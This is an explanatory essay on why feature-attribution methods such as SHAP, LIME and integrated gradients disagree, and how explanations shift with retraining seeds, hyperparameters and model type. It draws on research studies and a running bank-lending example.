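An average can't distinguish a feature that contributes 0.1 for everyone from one that contributes 1 for a tenth of people and nothing for the rest. Okeson et al. found this kind of difference in a model that uses US census data to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains (profits from selling assets) had an average absolute attribution of 0.73, compared with 0.43 for weekly working hours. But capital gains were among the three most important features for only 20% of people, and working hours for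 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by average but second by range (the gap between a feature's highest and lowest attributions), because a few people had extreme losses.

Seven of the developers then compared rankings based on four different summaries. They became less sure that they understood the model, as the researchers intended. One used the extra rankings to find unrealistically low blood pressure readings. Several worried about the time such comparisons would take. Seven people are too few to show how common these reactions are. The census figures show that a bank comparing two models by average attributions could miss a large difference in how they treat a minority of applicants.

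### How often do explainers disagree?

Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used several explainers for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers then measured disagreement among six explainers on four datasets. The explainers were LIME, KernelSHAP, plain slopes, slope times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Two datasets were tabular, covering 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each and 1,000 loan applicants with 20 each. The other two contained news articles and photographs. The researchers used enough samples that adding more made little difference, so sampling noise explains little of the disagreement.

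For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for multiple people. The slope-based explainers fell into two groups. Plain slopes agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and slope times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. The same pattern held for logistic regression, so explainers can disagree even when the model is simple.

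Disagreement was worse for the news articles. Krishna et al. compared the top 11 words in each explanation, and for most pairs of explainers, fewer than a tenth of those words had the same position in both rankings. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same image regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. This difference is partly due to the units, because an image has far more pixels than regions to rank.

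In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same defendant and chose which they would rely on. When KernelSHAP disagreed with the other explanation in a pair, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time. They chose slope times input least often, at 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third that one explanation fit their intuition better. In 23% of cases, they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

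Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky, because one purpose of an explanation is to reveal when a model does something unexpected. Someone who expects prior convictions to matter most may reject a faithful explanation that ranks age first. Fourteen participants said they encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no method for resolving the disagreements, and only two proposed measuring how well the explanations matched the model.

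### Why do they disagree?

One reason is that explainers approximate the model over different neighborhoods. Schwarzschild and colleagues credit Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) with a framework that describes all six explainers this way. Suppose a credit score rises with income up to a cap, and an applicant earns far more than the cap. The slope at that income is 0, because a small raise or pay cut wouldn't change the score. Integrated gradients with a baseline of no income gives income a large contribution, because losing all of it would lower the score. LIME's result falls between the two, depending on its kernel width. Bilodeau and colleagues summarize another of the framework's results, that any explainer of this kind has some neighborhood where its explanation doesn't match the model.

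Explainers can also have different targets. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, argues that a prediction often has more than one correct feature-based explanation, and that two common classes of explainer implicitly target different ones. One class targets Shapley values, and the other targets the minimal sufficient subset, a smallest set of features that is enough by itself to produce the prediction.

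Suppose one bank approves applicants who have both a steady income and a verified address, and another approves applicants who have either. For an applicant with both, the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2 at each bank, measured against someone with neither. The sufficient subsets differ, since the only one at the stricter bank is income and address together, while either feature alone is enough at the other. But sufficient subsets don't show how much each feature contributes. For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, getting the exact prediction requires both features, even though $x_1$ has three times the weight of $x_2$. Camburu adds that sometimes neither type of explanation gives a complete view of a decision.

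### The impossibility theorems

People often read a positive attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this inference can fail badly for SHAP, integrated gradients and any other explainer that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, the explainer treats each function on its own.

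For example, suppose models P and Q each have a single feature, $x$. P outputs $x$, while Q outputs $4x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $3 - 2x$ after that. At the input 1 with the baseline 0, completeness requires each model's attribution to equal its output at 1 minus its output at 0. Both models output 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, so both attributions are 1. But raising $x$ slightly above 1 increases P's output and lowers Q's.

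The theorem generalizes this. Suppose someone uses the attributions at one input to decide which of two behaviors a model has nearby, such as rising or falling. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognizing the one behavior and specificity the chance of recognizing the other, each for the least favorable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

and flipping a coin already achieves 1. The proof shows that, for any local behavior and any attribution, some model has both, because one can bend the function far from the input until the attribution comes out as desired. The reverse also holds, so models with identical behavior near an applicant can have very different attributions. The bank therefore can't tell from the SHAP values for one applicant whether its old and new models would respond in the same way to a raise.

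The theorem applies only when features can take many values, the baseline extends beyond the neighborhood of interest, and the class of models is flexible enough to bend in this way, which includes neural networks but not linear models. It also concerns attributions at only one input. A second explanation at 1.1 would distinguish P from Q, because P's attribution there is 1.1 and Q's is 0.8. Finally, the theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that models trained on real data behave this way.

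To address this last point, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They changed features by up to 10% of their range and checked how well the attributions predicted whether the output would change much, and in which direction. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, plain slopes, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, as expected for small changes. On images, no method did well.

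These results show that SHAP is a poor tool for questions about small changes, which one can often answer by querying the model directly. Suppose a model's output can't change faster than the feature does. To find out whether raising the feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\epsilon$, one can try $n$ random increases. By the formula of Bilodeau et al., this detects such a change with a probability of at least

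$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{\delta}\right)^n$$

and never gives a false alarm. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries are enough for 92%. The cost grows quickly when several features can change together, and for ten features it is about 20,000 queries.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two equally good models rely on different features from a correlated pair, a faithful ranking must differ between them. This problem arises because many models can be equally good, so it would remain even if everyone agreed on one explainer and its settings.

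### Can anything be done about it?

The easiest remedy is to report every setting. Tětková and colleagues say that without careful documentation, results from separate experiments generally can't be compared. For the bank, this means recording the background data, the rule for missing features, the number of samples and the random seed, and using the same choices for both models. Others can then check whether a difference remains when the settings change, although reporting them doesn't show which settings are right.

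Tuning the settings requires a measure of how good an explanation is, and none is generally accepted. In the barley study, the ranking of explainers depended on the measure and the type of damage. LIME came second for missing skin but sixth or seventh for a fungal infection, depending on how the researchers combined the scores. The measures also have settings, such as the color that replaces deleted pixels. Tuning the explainer separately for each model also introduces a new difference between the explanations the bank wants to compare.

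Another option is to average several explainers. Tětková et al. first converted the heatmaps to a common scale, since their raw values differ widely. On many measures the average did better than a randomly chosen explainer, and it sometimes beat the best one. But it came seventh and ninth out of 14 in the combined rankings, which the researchers think may be partly due to how they filled in missing scores. Averaging works well when several methods estimate the same quantity with independent errors. But some explainers measure different quantities, such as a slope and a total change, and averaging those gives a number that represents neither.

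Schwarzschild and colleagues change the model instead. They train neural networks to minimize

$$(1 - \lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{disagreement}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{task}}$ measures prediction errors and $\ell_{\text{disagreement}}$ is lower when plain slopes and integrated gradients are more strongly correlated. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims.

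On a dataset of California house prices, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the share of feature pairs that these two explainers put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%, although the training used neither. On an electricity dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

The researchers checked whether the explainers agreed because they had become uninformative. They added random features with no predictive value and counted how often one appeared among an explanation's top five features. The share of explanations where this happened fell from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on the electricity data, and from 43.1% to less than 1% for SmoothGrad on a bank marketing dataset. The trained networks also became more nearly linear, which partly explains the agreement, since a linear function has the same slope everywhere. But penalizing large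 weights, which also makes networks more linear, barely improved agreement.

This is good evidence that training can reduce disagreement without ruining the explanations. The training doesn't help the bank understand a model it already uses, because it produces a different model. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus doesn't inherently make a model more interpretable, and they didn't test whether consensus helps people make better decisions.

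Agreement between explainers also doesn't show that they are right. SHAP and integrated gradients both give an attribution of 1 for Models P and Q, yet the two models respond differently to a higher $x$.

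## Does the explanation change when a model is retrained with other hyperparameters?

Even if the bank keeps the same explainer and settings, its explanations can change when it retrains the model, because the data rarely determine every weight.

Suppose two features are always equal in the training data, and the correct output is four times their common value. A linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ then makes no errors on the data as long as $w_1 + w_2 = 4$. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, starts from random weights and repeatedly nudges each one in the direction that reduces the error. Because the two features are equal, every nudge changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays as it was at the start. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, this gives:

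| Starting weights | Final weights | Prediction at $(1, 1)$ | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 and 2 |
| 1 and −1 | 3 and 1 | 4 | 3 and 1 |
| −1 and 1 | 1 and 3 | 4 | 1 and 3 |

The three models agree on every input that looks like the training data, but the random start determines which feature seems more important. The explanation also depends on hyperparameters such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This gradually removes the difference between the two weights, so both end up near 2 from all three starts. Turning on weight decay would change two of the three explanations but hardly any predictions.

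Something similar happens in boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If two features are correlated, the one the first tree happens to use takes most of the signal they share. In an idealized version of boosting, *The Attribution Impossibility* derives that this feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the attribution of the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation, or about 5.3 times when $\rho$ is 0.9. The paper also reports unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets when only the seed changes. Some instability of this kind comes from the test data, since the share of unstable feature pairs fell from 37% to 23% when the test set stayed fixed.

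### 30,000 small networks

Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, asked whether hyperparameters affect explanations mainly by changing the predictions. They used small convolutional networks that other researchers had already trained, 30,000 for each of four standard image datasets: CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object), SVHN (house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Those researchers had kept the architecture and random seed the same throughout and drawn each network's hyperparameters at random, including the learning rate, the rule for adjusting the weights, the spread of the starting weights and the strength of dropout, which switches off random units during training.

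Because the hyperparameters were random and independent of each other, Karimi and colleagues could treat them like treatments in a medical trial. To find the effect of one adjustment rule on a given image, for example, they compared networks trained with it to networks trained with the others, averaging over the remaining hyperparameters. They measured the effect on the prediction, meaning the probabilities of the ten classes, and on the heatmaps of four explainers. Three were plain slopes, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The fourth was Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the patterns that a convolutional layer detects, weighted by how strongly the class score depends on each. For two predictions or two heatmaps $a$ and $b$, the main measure of difference was

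$$2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\|a-b\|^2\right)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the scale. It is 0 if they are identical and approaches 2 as they move apart.

The researchers sorted the networks into eight groups by accuracy and compared networks only within a group. They then checked whether the hyperparameters that changed the predictions most also changed the heatmaps most. As a reference, they included a dummy explainer that returns the prediction, so the correlation between the two effects is 1 by construction.

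For plain slopes and integrated gradients, the correlation was higher in the more accurate groups, but it never went much above 0.5 and fell again among the top 1% of networks. In that group, the hyperparameters hardly affected the predictions any more but still affected the heatmaps about as much as in the weaker groups.

A hyperparameter can change a heatmap by changing the prediction that the heatmap explains, or it can change the heatmap while the prediction stays the same. To separate these effects, Karimi and colleagues shuffled the predictions among the networks, recomputed each heatmap for the prediction its network had received, and calculated the correlations again. They attributed the remaining correlation to a direct effect of the hyperparameters, and the drop in correlation to the effect through the predictions. The effect through the predictions was smaller than the dummy explainer's,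 and the gap widened as accuracy rose. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, nearly all the influence was direct. This is a poor result for Grad-CAM in particular, which had arguably passed a well-known earlier test that compares the heatmaps of trained and untrained networks. The researchers call their separation approximate because the standard methods for it don't carry over easily to whole images and nonlinear effects.

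### Should an explanation vary only with the prediction?

Karimi and colleagues argue that if people want to understand a prediction, hyperparameters should influence the explanation mostly through that prediction. They therefore treat a large direct effect on the explanation as a defect.

This test seems too strict. In the example with two equal features, training from a different starting point changes the contributions from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3 but leaves the prediction at 4. The whole effect is direct, so the explainer fails the test, even though its contributions are correct for both models. An explainer that gave the same contributions for both would be wrong about at least one of them. The researchers point out that the dummy explainer passes perfectly but explains nothing.

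Hyperparameters work by changing the trained weights, and the direct effect includes everything the new weights do apart from changing the prediction. Part of this effect may be a real change in what the network relies on, and part may be an artifact of the explainer. The results for SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM fit either possibility. One could tell them apart by covering the regions that the heatmap highlights for one network but not the other, and checking whether the two networks' outputs respond differently.

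How far a model's predictions constrain its slopes depends on whether "prediction" means the label or the score. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that two models can give every input the same label and still have unrelated slopes almost everywhere. To illustrate their construction, suppose a bank approves an applicant whenever $x$ is positive, using $x$ itself as the score. A second model could use the score $\sin x + 2$ for positive $x$ and $\sin x - 2$ for negative $x$. It makes the same decisions, but its slope varies between −1 and 1, while the first model's slope is always 1. Any bounded, reasonably smooth function would work in place of the sine. Two models with the same score for every possible input would also have the same slopes, but retraining a network almost never produces that degree of agreement.

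The results for the "best" networks also call for caution. When predictions barely vary within a group, that alone can lower their correlation with the heatmaps. The networks were also tiny, with three convolutional layers and 4,970 adjustable numbers. The top 1% on CIFAR-10 classified only 50% to 57% of the images correctly, whereas the larger networks that Apicella and colleagues trained on the same dataset averaged about 86%. On MNIST, though, the top group reached 97% to 98%. All the networks shared one architecture, so the study can't show the effect of changing a network's depth or width, which are among the hyperparameters people adjust most.

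### Changing only the random seed

A random seed is a cleaner test than a hyperparameter, because nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. Black and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on each of several datasets, changing either the seed or a single training example. They drew 24 networks at a time and compared the plain slopes of every pair on the same test inputs. The table shows the average overlap among the top five features for five tabular datasets. The last column gives the overlap between explanations of *different* inputs by the same network, as a reference for the comparison of seeds:

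| Dataset | New seed | One training example removed | Different inputs, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Warfarin (drug dosing) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Seizure | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

For German Credit, two networks that differ only in their seed share between one and two of their top five features on average. That is barely more than the overlap between one network's explanations of two unrelated applicants. For the income data, such networks share most of their top features. German Credit has only 800 training examples, so the data constrain the network less. For 57% of its test applicants, at least two of the 24 networks predicted different outcomes, so some of the differences in the explanations probably accompany different predictions.

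In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) removed that complication by comparing explanations only where two networks predicted the same class. They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news articles, varied only the starting weights, and kept the networks within five percentage points of the best accuracy. The average distance between two networks' class probabilities was at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their top features often differed considerably. With slope-based explainers on the simpler tabular data, the top features differed even though the attributions were numerically close, so part of the disagreement probably comes from near-ties between features.

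Language models show the problem as well. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one pretrained French model 200 times to distinguish news from opinion articles. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. They explained the classification of two short news texts with a version of LRP. The relevance scores of different networks correlated at about 0.15 for one text and 0.39 for the other, and barely more when only the 100 most accurate networks were compared. In another example, two seeds gave heatmaps that emphasized punctuation and conjunctions, while a third emphasized nouns such as "government" and "parties". The correlations come from only two texts, and LRP can react to internal differences that don't affect the output. Still, all 200 networks started from the same pretrained weights, so one might have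 expected them to differ less.

The lowest figures come from *Agree to Disagree* (2021), in which Watson, Hasan and Al Moubayed varied the seed, the order of the training data and dropout. The consistency of explanations was about 33% for a network that reads chest X-rays and close to 0 for several networks trained on handwritten digits. Consistency here is low when it is easy to tell from an explanation which of two networks it belongs to, so it does not measure overlap. Two networks could highlight nearly the same pixels and still score close to 0 if one of them always gave a certain corner slightly more weight.

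### Which source of randomness matters most?

Changing the seed usually changes several things at once. To separate their effects, Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training data, only in the dropout pattern, or in all three. They used three tabular and two image datasets and explained the predictions with plain slopes, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP. They compared explanations only when the predictions matched.

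On the tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally shared fewer top features than networks that differed only in data order or dropout pattern. Varying everything at once gave similar results to varying the starting weights alone. This pattern held broadly for all four explainers. It also fits the example with two equal features, where the starting weights fully determine how the model divides credit between them and the data order has no effect.

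On the images, the three sources differed much less, perhaps because convolutional networks tend to learn similar low-level patterns whatever their starting weights. But the tabular networks had a different architecture, so the study can't separate the effect of the data from that of the network. The researchers also used the same single set of starting weights whenever they held the weights fixed, and data order might matter more with a less favorable set.

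In the tabular results, different starting weights tended to produce the fewest near-best networks, because accuracy varied more, but explanations of how those few networks used the features differed the most. The number of good models a task allows is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations will differ.

### What changes after an update?

Banks retrain their models regularly, and each new model may need different explainer settings. Müller and colleagues tested how many samples or steps each explainer needed before adding more made little difference. The number varied even between networks that differed only in their starting weights. For integrated gradients on the news articles, one of the 20 networks needed just 25 steps, while two needed 300. These were the lowest and highest values tested, so the test could not have shown a larger difference. The software's default settings,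 25 samples for KernelSHAP and 50 for LIME, were too low for many of the networks. If the bank kept the settings it had tuned on the old model, it could mistake extra noise in the new explanations for a change in the model. It should either repeat the tuning after every update or choose settings high enough for both models.

Explanations that the bank has already issued are a harder problem. Suppose it rejected an applicant using the model with weights 3 and 1, and told them that the first feature mattered most. The applicant raises that feature by 1, expecting 3 more points. If the bank has since retrained the model and the weights are now 1 and 3, they gain only 1 point. The explanation still correctly describes the original decision, but it is no longer good advice. *The Attribution Impossibility* raises a related concern about the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants. When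 income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, the main reason stated in a notice could depend on the training seed.

Müller and colleagues warn that an explanation computed for one model shouldn't be reused for another, however similarly the two perform. Storing explanations that take a lot of computation avoids repeating it, but this only works until the model changes. A bank that stores explanations should record which version of the model each one describes, and treat any advice in them as out of date after an update.

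Always using the same seed would make the bank's training runs easier to repeat, although Apicella and colleagues recommend recording the random states for starting weights, data order and dropout separately, together with the software and hardware. The resulting explanation would be just as arbitrary, because another seed would have been just as good. The explanation can also still change when the data changes. Removing one training example from German Credit reduced the overlap in top features to 0.49, and an ordinary update changes far more than one example.

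### Averaging over several models

The bank could instead train several models with different seeds and average their attributions. Black and colleagues found that averaging slopes over ensembles of 5 to 20 networks made the explanations much more consistent from one ensemble to the next, roughly doubling agreement on their main measures. *Agree to Disagree* found little benefit from ensembles, perhaps because its measure picks up even small systematic differences.

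What the average explains depends on which model the bank uses. For Shapley values with a fixed baseline, the average attribution over $M$ models is exactly the attribution for the model that averages their outputs:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_j(f_m) = \phi_j\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m\right)$$

If the bank scores applicants by averaging two models, one with weights 3 and 1 and the other with weights 1 and 3, then contributions of 2 and 2 faithfully explain the score. They don't explain it if the bank uses only the first model, because its decision then depended three times as much on the first feature as on the second.

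The equation also fails if one averages absolute values. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends averaging them over about 25 models to rank features across a whole dataset. If a feature adds 1 point in one model and subtracts 1 in another, its average importance is 1, although it has no effect on the averaged score. Such a ranking shows how much models of this kind tend to use a feature, which may be what a scientist wants to know about the data, but it doesn't explain any particular decision.

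How many models are enough depends on how close two features are. If their importance differs by $\Delta$ on average, and this difference varies between models with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the paper's formula requires at least

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. Assuming the average difference is normally distributed, this keeps the chance of ranking the two features in the wrong order at about 5%. With a gap of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the bank would need 25 models. If the gap is zero, no number of models will settle the order, and the correct result is a tie.

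A stable average can hide disagreement between models. If two features each have an average contribution of 2, both models could weigh them equally, or one model could favor the first feature and the other the second. Apicella and colleagues therefore advise also reporting the spread, for example as a standard deviation or the share of models in which each feature is among the most important.

*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) proposes keeping only the comparisons that hold in every good model. In the bank's case, suppose a third feature contributes 0.5 in both models. The bank could then report that the first two features matter more than the third, without ranking the first two against each other. This method takes account of a single model that differs from the rest, which an average would hide. The drawback is that one unusual model can rule out a comparison that holds in all the others,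 so adding models can only shorten the list of comparisons the bank can report.

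## Do equally accurate models of different kinds give the same explanation?

A bank may have to choose between different kinds of model with similar accuracy, such as a logistic regression and boosted trees. In March 2026, Thackshanaramana published a large test of whether this choice affects explanations, using 24 public datasets on subjects such as credit, medicine and criminal justice.

The study trained five models on each dataset, with default hyperparameters and three seeds. Three were versions of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), one was a random forest, which averages many separately trained trees, and one was a logistic regression. On average, all five gave the same label to 68.3% of the test cases. The study kept only those cases, 9,351 in total, and explained every model's prediction with SHAP. Five models form 10 pairs, which makes 93,510 comparisons:

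| Pair of models | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two versions of boosted trees | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Random forest and boosted trees | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Logistic regression and any tree model | 0.40 to 0.43 |

Agreement averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. Overall, 35.4% of the comparisons fell below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement. That share was 12.3% for a dataset on forged banknotes with four features and 61.4% for a text dataset with 856 features.

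The disagreement often involved the most important features. For 200 people in a census dataset, XGBoost and the logistic regression predicted the same income class. XGBoost's main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex among the top features would flag only the logistic regression. XGBoost may still use information about sex, because the relationship feature has values such as "husband" and "wife".

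### How a linear model divides the credit

One reason for such differences is that a linear model can't represent interactions. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a loan applicant has a steady income and $x_2$ be 1 if they have a verified address, and suppose all four combinations are equally common. A tree model has learned the score $x_1 + 4x_1x_2$, so an address helps only people with a steady income. The linear model closest to it, by average squared error, is $-1 + 3x_1 + 2x_2$. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 3:

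| Steady income | Verified address | Tree model's score | Linear model's score | Both decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | −1 | Reject |
| Yes | No | 1 | 2 | Reject |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 | Reject |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | 4 | Approve |

For the applicant with a steady income but no verified address, the tree model's SHAP values are +1 for income and −1.5 for the address. The linear model's are +1.5 and −1, so the order of importance is reversed. In the tree model, the missing address lowers this applicant's score by 4 points, but it wouldn't change the score of someone without a steady income. The linear model has to subtract the same amount for everyone, so it subtracts the average of the two effects, 2 points. Both explanations are correct, and both models make the same decision about every applicant.

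### Equal labels and unequal scores

The two models are still different functions, because their scores differ. If they gave equal scores for every combination of features that SHAP evaluates, their exact SHAP values would be equal. The study matched only labels, so a model that assigns a label a probability of 51% counts as agreeing with one that assigns it 99%. Repeating the comparison on cases where the probabilities are also close would be informative, although SHAP values would still depend on the models' outputs on other inputs.

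The models in the study also weren't quite equally accurate: XGBoost averaged 82.7% and the logistic regression 79.2%. If XGBoost gained some of its advantage from interactions between features, faithful explanations of the two models should differ.

The study also used different versions of SHAP for different models. For the logistic regression, it used KernelSHAP, which normally fills in missing features independently of the known ones. For the tree models, it used TreeSHAP, which calculates the values exactly from the branches of the trees and, according to the study, fills in missing features conditionally. When features are correlated, this difference alone can change their ranking. Rerunning KernelSHAP on the same model changed the values little, which rules out sampling noise but not an effect of the different SHAP versions.

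A smaller test on five datasets used LIME for all the models. The average correlation was 0.658 between tree models and 0.580 between trees and the logistic regression, so the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. The study attributes this to LIME, which approximates every model with a linear one and so hides some of the difference between the kinds. Part of the original gap may also have come from using two versions of SHAP.

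At least one of the study's examples is also weaker than it seems. For the defendant whose main factor is prior convictions in one model and age in the other, the study reports a rank correlation of 0.30 between the two explanations. But the weights it lists give about 0.66 if a feature missing from one list is ranked last there. The top two features still swap places, but a correlation of 0.66 isn't substantial disagreement by the study's own threshold.

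### Does the seed change XGBoost at all?

To show that the kind of model causes the disagreement, the study ran a second experiment on 20 datasets with the training data held fixed. Explanations from XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369, while those from two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of 1.000 on every dataset. The study concludes that randomness in training explains none of the disagreement.

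However, XGBoost's default settings use every row and every feature to build each tree, so changing the seed doesn't change the model. If the second experiment used the default settings, as the main one did, it compared each model with an identical copy. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) identify random selection of rows and features as the source of randomness in training boosted trees. They turned on this random selection and trained 100 boosted models to predict how a car would behave in a traffic scene. The models' performance differed by at most 2%, but the paper reports significant disagreement among their explanations.

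Neural networks provide a more realistic comparison because their training is random by default. In another of Thackshanaramana's experiments, explanations from two neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, barely higher than the 0.509 between a neural network and either a tree model or a linear model. Retraining a neural network therefore seems to change the explanation almost as much as switching to another kind of model. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this result complicates the study's account.

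### Do the theorem's assumptions fit together?

The study also presents a theorem stating that if the true relationship contains an interaction, tree models' explanations agree more with each other than with those of linear models, and collecting more data doesn't close the gap. The proof includes the claims that two tree models with the same labels end up with the same SHAP values, given enough data, and that a tree model and a linear model with the same labels do not.

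These steps conflict if SHAP explains the label. The first argument then applies to any two models that predict the same labels, including a tree model and a linear model. In the loan example, SHAP can explain the decision (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) instead of the score. For the applicant with only a steady income, the SHAP values are then +0.125 for income and −0.375 for the address in both models.

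If SHAP explains the score, the second step can hold, as the example shows. But the first step no longer follows, because two tree models can give the same labels and different scores. The theorem would need a further assumption, such as that the scores of all the tree models approach the same function, which is plausible for flexible models with enough data. So the proof doesn't establish the general result, although interactions can cause the kind of disagreement it describes.

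### More data and other architectures

Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about data. They considered 17 kinds of model, picked the best three for each of five datasets, and trained them on increasingly large samples. With fewer than 128 examples, the SHAP values varied widely. On three datasets, the models' explanations moved clearly closer to a consensus as the sample grew.

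This doesn't show that different kinds of model converge on one explanation. For two of the datasets, all three selected models were tree-based. The consensus was also the average of the selected models' explanations at the largest sample size, so each model could move closer to it just by approaching its own final explanation. In the loan example, unlimited data would make both explanations perfectly stable, but the address would still contribute −1.5 in one model and −1 in the other.

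It can also be hard to find equally accurate models of different kinds. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models from six families, including linear models and neural networks. For California house prices, 16 models had an error within 15% of the best model's, and all 16 were boosted trees. For wine quality, 27 models were within that range, all boosted trees or forests.

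Within these groups, SHAP gave different top features for 10% to 12% of model pairs, and LIME did for at most 3%. When the top features differed, the researchers shifted each feature's value slightly and checked whether each model was more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. For SHAP, this check failed in 76% of cases on the housing data and 66% on the wine data. The researchers suspect that many of the differences come from the explainer. But SHAP values don't measure the effect of a small shift, so a failed check doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong.

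In studies of images, explanations agree more across models. *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures* (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2023) used one network's explanation to select the important parts of each photograph, then showed only those parts to other networks. Two convolutional networks were given selections from a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. Their accuracy fell only from 75.9% to 71.9% and from 77.3% to 73.1%. With another explainer, Grad-CAM, accuracy fell to about 44%.

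The result shows that what is enough for one network is often nearly enough for another, but not that the networks rely on the same pixels. If either an animal's head or its body is enough to recognize it, a network that normally uses the body may still succeed when given only the head. The study also doesn't report how well the networks did with random selections of the same size.

### What do all good models share?

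If good models can give different explanations, one response is to look for what they have in common. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, do this for the importance of a feature across a whole dataset. They define a model's reliance on a feature as

$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{error when the feature is shuffled}}{\text{ordinary error}}$$

A reliance of 1 means that shuffling leaves the error unchanged, and 2 means that it doubles the error. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set, which contains the near-best models of a chosen class.

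Take again the two features that are always equal, where any linear model with $w_1 + w_2 = 4$ fits the data. If each feature has a variance of 1 and the outcome contains unpredictable noise with a variance of 1, all these models have the same average squared error, 1. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the error to $1 + 2w_1^2$. With weights of 3 and 1, the reliance is 19 on the first feature and 3 on the second. If the weights can be anything from 0 to 4, the range for each feature is 1 to 33, so a good model can rely heavily on $x_1$ or not use it at all. If the range began well above 1, every good model in the class would rely on the feature.

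Fisher and colleagues say that the range should reflect the prediction problem itself and not one analyst's choices. They also used it to study COMPAS, a secret commercial model that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They found models that predicted the score well from public records, and assumed that at least one of these relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. Under that assumption, the range must include COMPAS's own reliance. They concluded that race, sex and features that stand in for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score.

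The range covers only the class of models the analyst chooses, so a range for linear models may leave out how good tree models use a feature. The highest and lowest values are also hard to find for complicated classes, and calculating them for neural networks remained an open problem. In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng instead propose sampling a few good models whose attributions differ as much as possible.

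*Partial Order in Chaos* explains a single prediction with a partial order that keeps only the statements that hold in every good model. In the loan example, the tree model and the linear model rank income and address differently for the applicant with only a steady income. But in both models, income counts in the applicant's favor and the missing address counts against them, so the bank could still report the sign of each feature's effect. The paper applies its method to additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, three classes for which checking the whole Rashomon set is feasible. Each analysis covers only one class, though, so a statement that holds for every good random forest may still fail for a good linear model.

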